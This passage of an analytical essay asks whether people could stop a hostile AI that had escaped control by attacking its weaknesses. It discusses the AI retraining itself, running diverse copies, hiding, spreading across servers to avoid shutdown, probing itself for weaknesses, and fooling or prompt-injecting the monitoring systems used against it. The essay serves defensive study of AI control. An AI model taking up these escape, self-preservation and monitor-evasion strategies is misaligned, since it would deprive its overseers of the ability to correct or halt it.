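Bales accepts the weaker claim that AI will tend towards immunity to exploitation, especially in situations that it is likely to meet and that carry a serious risk. Many capable people would be trying to exploit a hostile AI, so it would have more reason to harden itself than the AI systems he mainly has in mind. But his argument about trades does not cover an AI that misreads an image or obeys a planted instruction, because an AI with perfectly consistent preferences could still act on a false report.

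Bales's point that robustness involves a tradeoff applies here. Robust image classifiers are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures, and a hostile AI that hardened itself might have to accept a similar loss. It would probably concentrate on the attacks it considered most likely, so people could still try the ones it had judged too unlikely to defend against.

### What the AI could do

Retraining is the most direct way for the AI to harden itself, but it could change what the AI wants. Bales gives the example of an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it built a successor with consistent preferences, the successor might pay to exchange C for A, even though the original AI prefers C. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a rogue model flees instead of designing a successor, which it considers too risky because it can't be sure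 of passing on its goals. Smaller repairs are less likely to change the AI's goals, but repairs of this kind left KataGo vulnerable to the next ring attack.

An AI that kept learning from attacks would let its opponents influence its training data, and FAR.AI warns that they could poison that data. For example, people might stage attacks to teach the AI to ignore a type of message that later mattered.

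The AI could filter what it reads, but adaptive attacks have defeated many filters, and a strict filter would block information the AI needs. Ordinary code that forbids dangerous actions would help against planted commands, but not against a context bomb.

A hostile AI might protect itself better by running several different versions of itself. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping each of five versions. It would stop all five only about 3% of the time if those chances were independent, but 50% of the time if the versions all shared the same weakness. Copies of one model would come close to sharing every weakness, while versions trained separately might fail more independently. But separate training again raises the problem of passing on the AI's goals, and versions with different goals might not cooperate.

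Hiding would deny people the access they need to develop attacks against the AI. But it would also limit what the AI could do, since trading, hacking and giving orders all require interacting with somebody. Vox reports that a rogue AI would probably copy itself across many servers to avoid being shut down. Each copy would make it harder to stop but give people another chance to seize its weights.

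A hostile AI's best option may be to attack itself before its opponents do. It would have white-box access to itself and know its design better than they did. It could also test as many copies as it liked, and would lose nothing when an attack succeeded. The likely obstacles are its own blind spots and the computing power required. In Go, finding the attacks took far more computing power than repairing the program.

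The third premise is therefore too strong. The AI can find some weaknesses before people do, and more general changes, such as a different training method, might remove others that nobody has found. But it can't target a weakness it doesn't know about, or check that such a weakness is gone.

### What people would need

People could develop an attack much more easily if they had a copy of the AI's weights to practise on in private. Developers might still have the version that escaped, and attacks sometimes carry over to a retrained system, as one did between two separately repaired versions of KataGo. But an attack developed on the old version would be less reliable the more the AI had changed since it escaped.

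Without a copy of the AI, people would have to query the AI itself, which would show it what they were trying. It could stop replying or train on their attempts. A cautious AI might not allow even the few dozen queries that are enough to defeat some of today's models.

They would also need enough time, because a search that takes a month is no use if the AI can do its worst damage in a week. And they would need a channel, meaning an input that they can control and the AI reads. This might be a file on a network the AI is likely to break into, or a public web page. But a public page could also warn the AI if one of its copies examined the text in isolation first.

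Finally, the attack would have to do something useful, as the fourth premise assumes. Most attacks that researchers study produce a wrong label, a lost game or a forbidden reply. Tracebit's planted texts did stop agents, but those agents had safety training that a hostile AI might have removed. An attack could also yield information. One reader of FAR.AI's analysis suggested that people who suspected an AI of secretly breaking into a server could jailbreak the AI into admitting it, then check the server.

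A halt achieves less if the AI has spread. Vox says that killing a rogue AI might require killing large parts of the internet. Vermeer (2025) considers such a shutdown in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, along with specialised AI tools and electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even an unreliable attack on the AI itself would be more attractive than a shutdown or a pulse, because people could try it without wrecking their own infrastructure.

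Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. These limits mean it would not be all-powerful, but people can use a limit only if they know how to turn it into an attack and have the access to carry it out.

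### How often the AI would be exposed

Even if people kept finding attacks, the AI might be vulnerable only some of the time. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people take 30 days on average to find a new attack. The AI notices it at once and repairs the weakness in 3 days, after which people start looking again. If $s$ is the search time and $r$ the repair time, the share of time during which the AI is exposed is

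$$\frac{r}{s+r}=\frac{3}{33}\approx 9\%$$

In a year, people would have about 11 opportunities, each lasting three days. If the repair took an hour, they would have about 12, each lasting an hour, and the AI would be exposed only 0.14% of the time. The speed of repair therefore matters a great deal. The best method in Peng's experiments needed only one example of a jailbreak strategy to block most variants of it, whereas KataGo's official repairs took months.

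The calculation assumes that the AI learns of each attack as soon as people find it. If they found attacks on a private copy, they could keep them secret, and the AI would stay exposed until it happened to change in the right way. After a year at the same pace they would have 12. If each had an independent 20% chance of still working on the current version, the chance that at least one worked would be

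$$1-0.8^{12}\approx 93\%$$

Assuming independence is optimistic, because one thorough retraining might make all 12 attacks useless at once. People would also not know which attacks still worked. Testing an attack might reveal it to the AI, but without testing, they might rely on one that had stopped working months before.

One use of an attack may be enough if it halts every important copy of the AI long enough for people to disconnect its machines or delete its weights, because a halted AI can't repair itself. But the attack is wasted if it stops only one copy and the others see this, work out what happened and retrain. People would therefore do best to save a good attack until they were ready to act on its success, although waiting gives the AI more time to find the weakness itself.

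The average also doesn't show when the AI is vulnerable. An AI that is vulnerable 9% of the time may still be safe during the few days that decide the outcome. A commenter on FAR.AI's analysis observed that an exploitable AI that takes over the world is no longer exploitable, because nobody is left to exploit it. So even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because new attacks might always exist without people having one that works when they need it.

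### When the defenders' own AI has the same weakness

People would probably rely on AI systems to detect, investigate and attack a hostile AI, and those systems would be vulnerable too. In its analysis, FAR.AI is mainly concerned about vulnerabilities in helper systems, which people use to train or check a more powerful AI, and less about those in the powerful AI itself. If the powerful AI can fool the helper systems, people may not learn that it is hostile until after they deploy it.

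This risk depends on whether the AI has the ability and an incentive to fool the helper. When a helper scores an AI's answers during training, the AI earns a higher score by exploiting the helper's mistakes, so FAR.AI rates the risk as high. It rates the risk as low to medium for tools that only inspect a finished system, partly because an AI has little direct control over its own weights. However, if an expensive system fails a check, its developer will probably adjust the training and try again rather than abandon it, which gives the AI several chances to get past the same tool.

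One reader objected that training with human feedback doesn't need a robust helper. Whenever the AI exploits a mistake, people see the result and correct the helper, so poor robustness only means that they have to give more feedback. The reply was that they might need vastly more, and that developers try to collect as little as possible because it is expensive. The objection is stronger while people can still recognise a bad answer. It is much weaker for an AI that has already escaped human control, since nobody is correcting the helpers between its attacks.

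*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* found that more capable models are both harder for weaker models to attack and better at attacking them. A hostile AI that was more capable than the systems guarding against it would therefore have the advantage in both attack and defense. A program searching for the AI's weaknesses would have to read its replies, and the AI could hide a prompt injection in them. The AI could also study many of the defenders' systems in advance, because companies publish the weights of these systems or sell access to them.

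People can depend less on vulnerable AI by using ordinary code to limit what their systems may do, keeping some systems off the internet, and having humans check the most important decisions. FAR.AI is most enthusiastic about methods that keep working when some of the AI systems involved fail, because researchers have neglected these methods and have made only modest progress on robustness. If robustness is never solved, FAR.AI expects AI developers and governments to fall back on deterrence, which would be unstable because it is often hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack.

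Better robustness would protect these helper systems, but a hostile AI could use the same methods to protect itself. The reader who suggested leaving secret weaknesses in AI systems still guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm. The reply was that if a practical solution exists, very advanced AI will eventually find it and make itself robust. The period in which an AI is dangerous but still exploitable might then be quite short.
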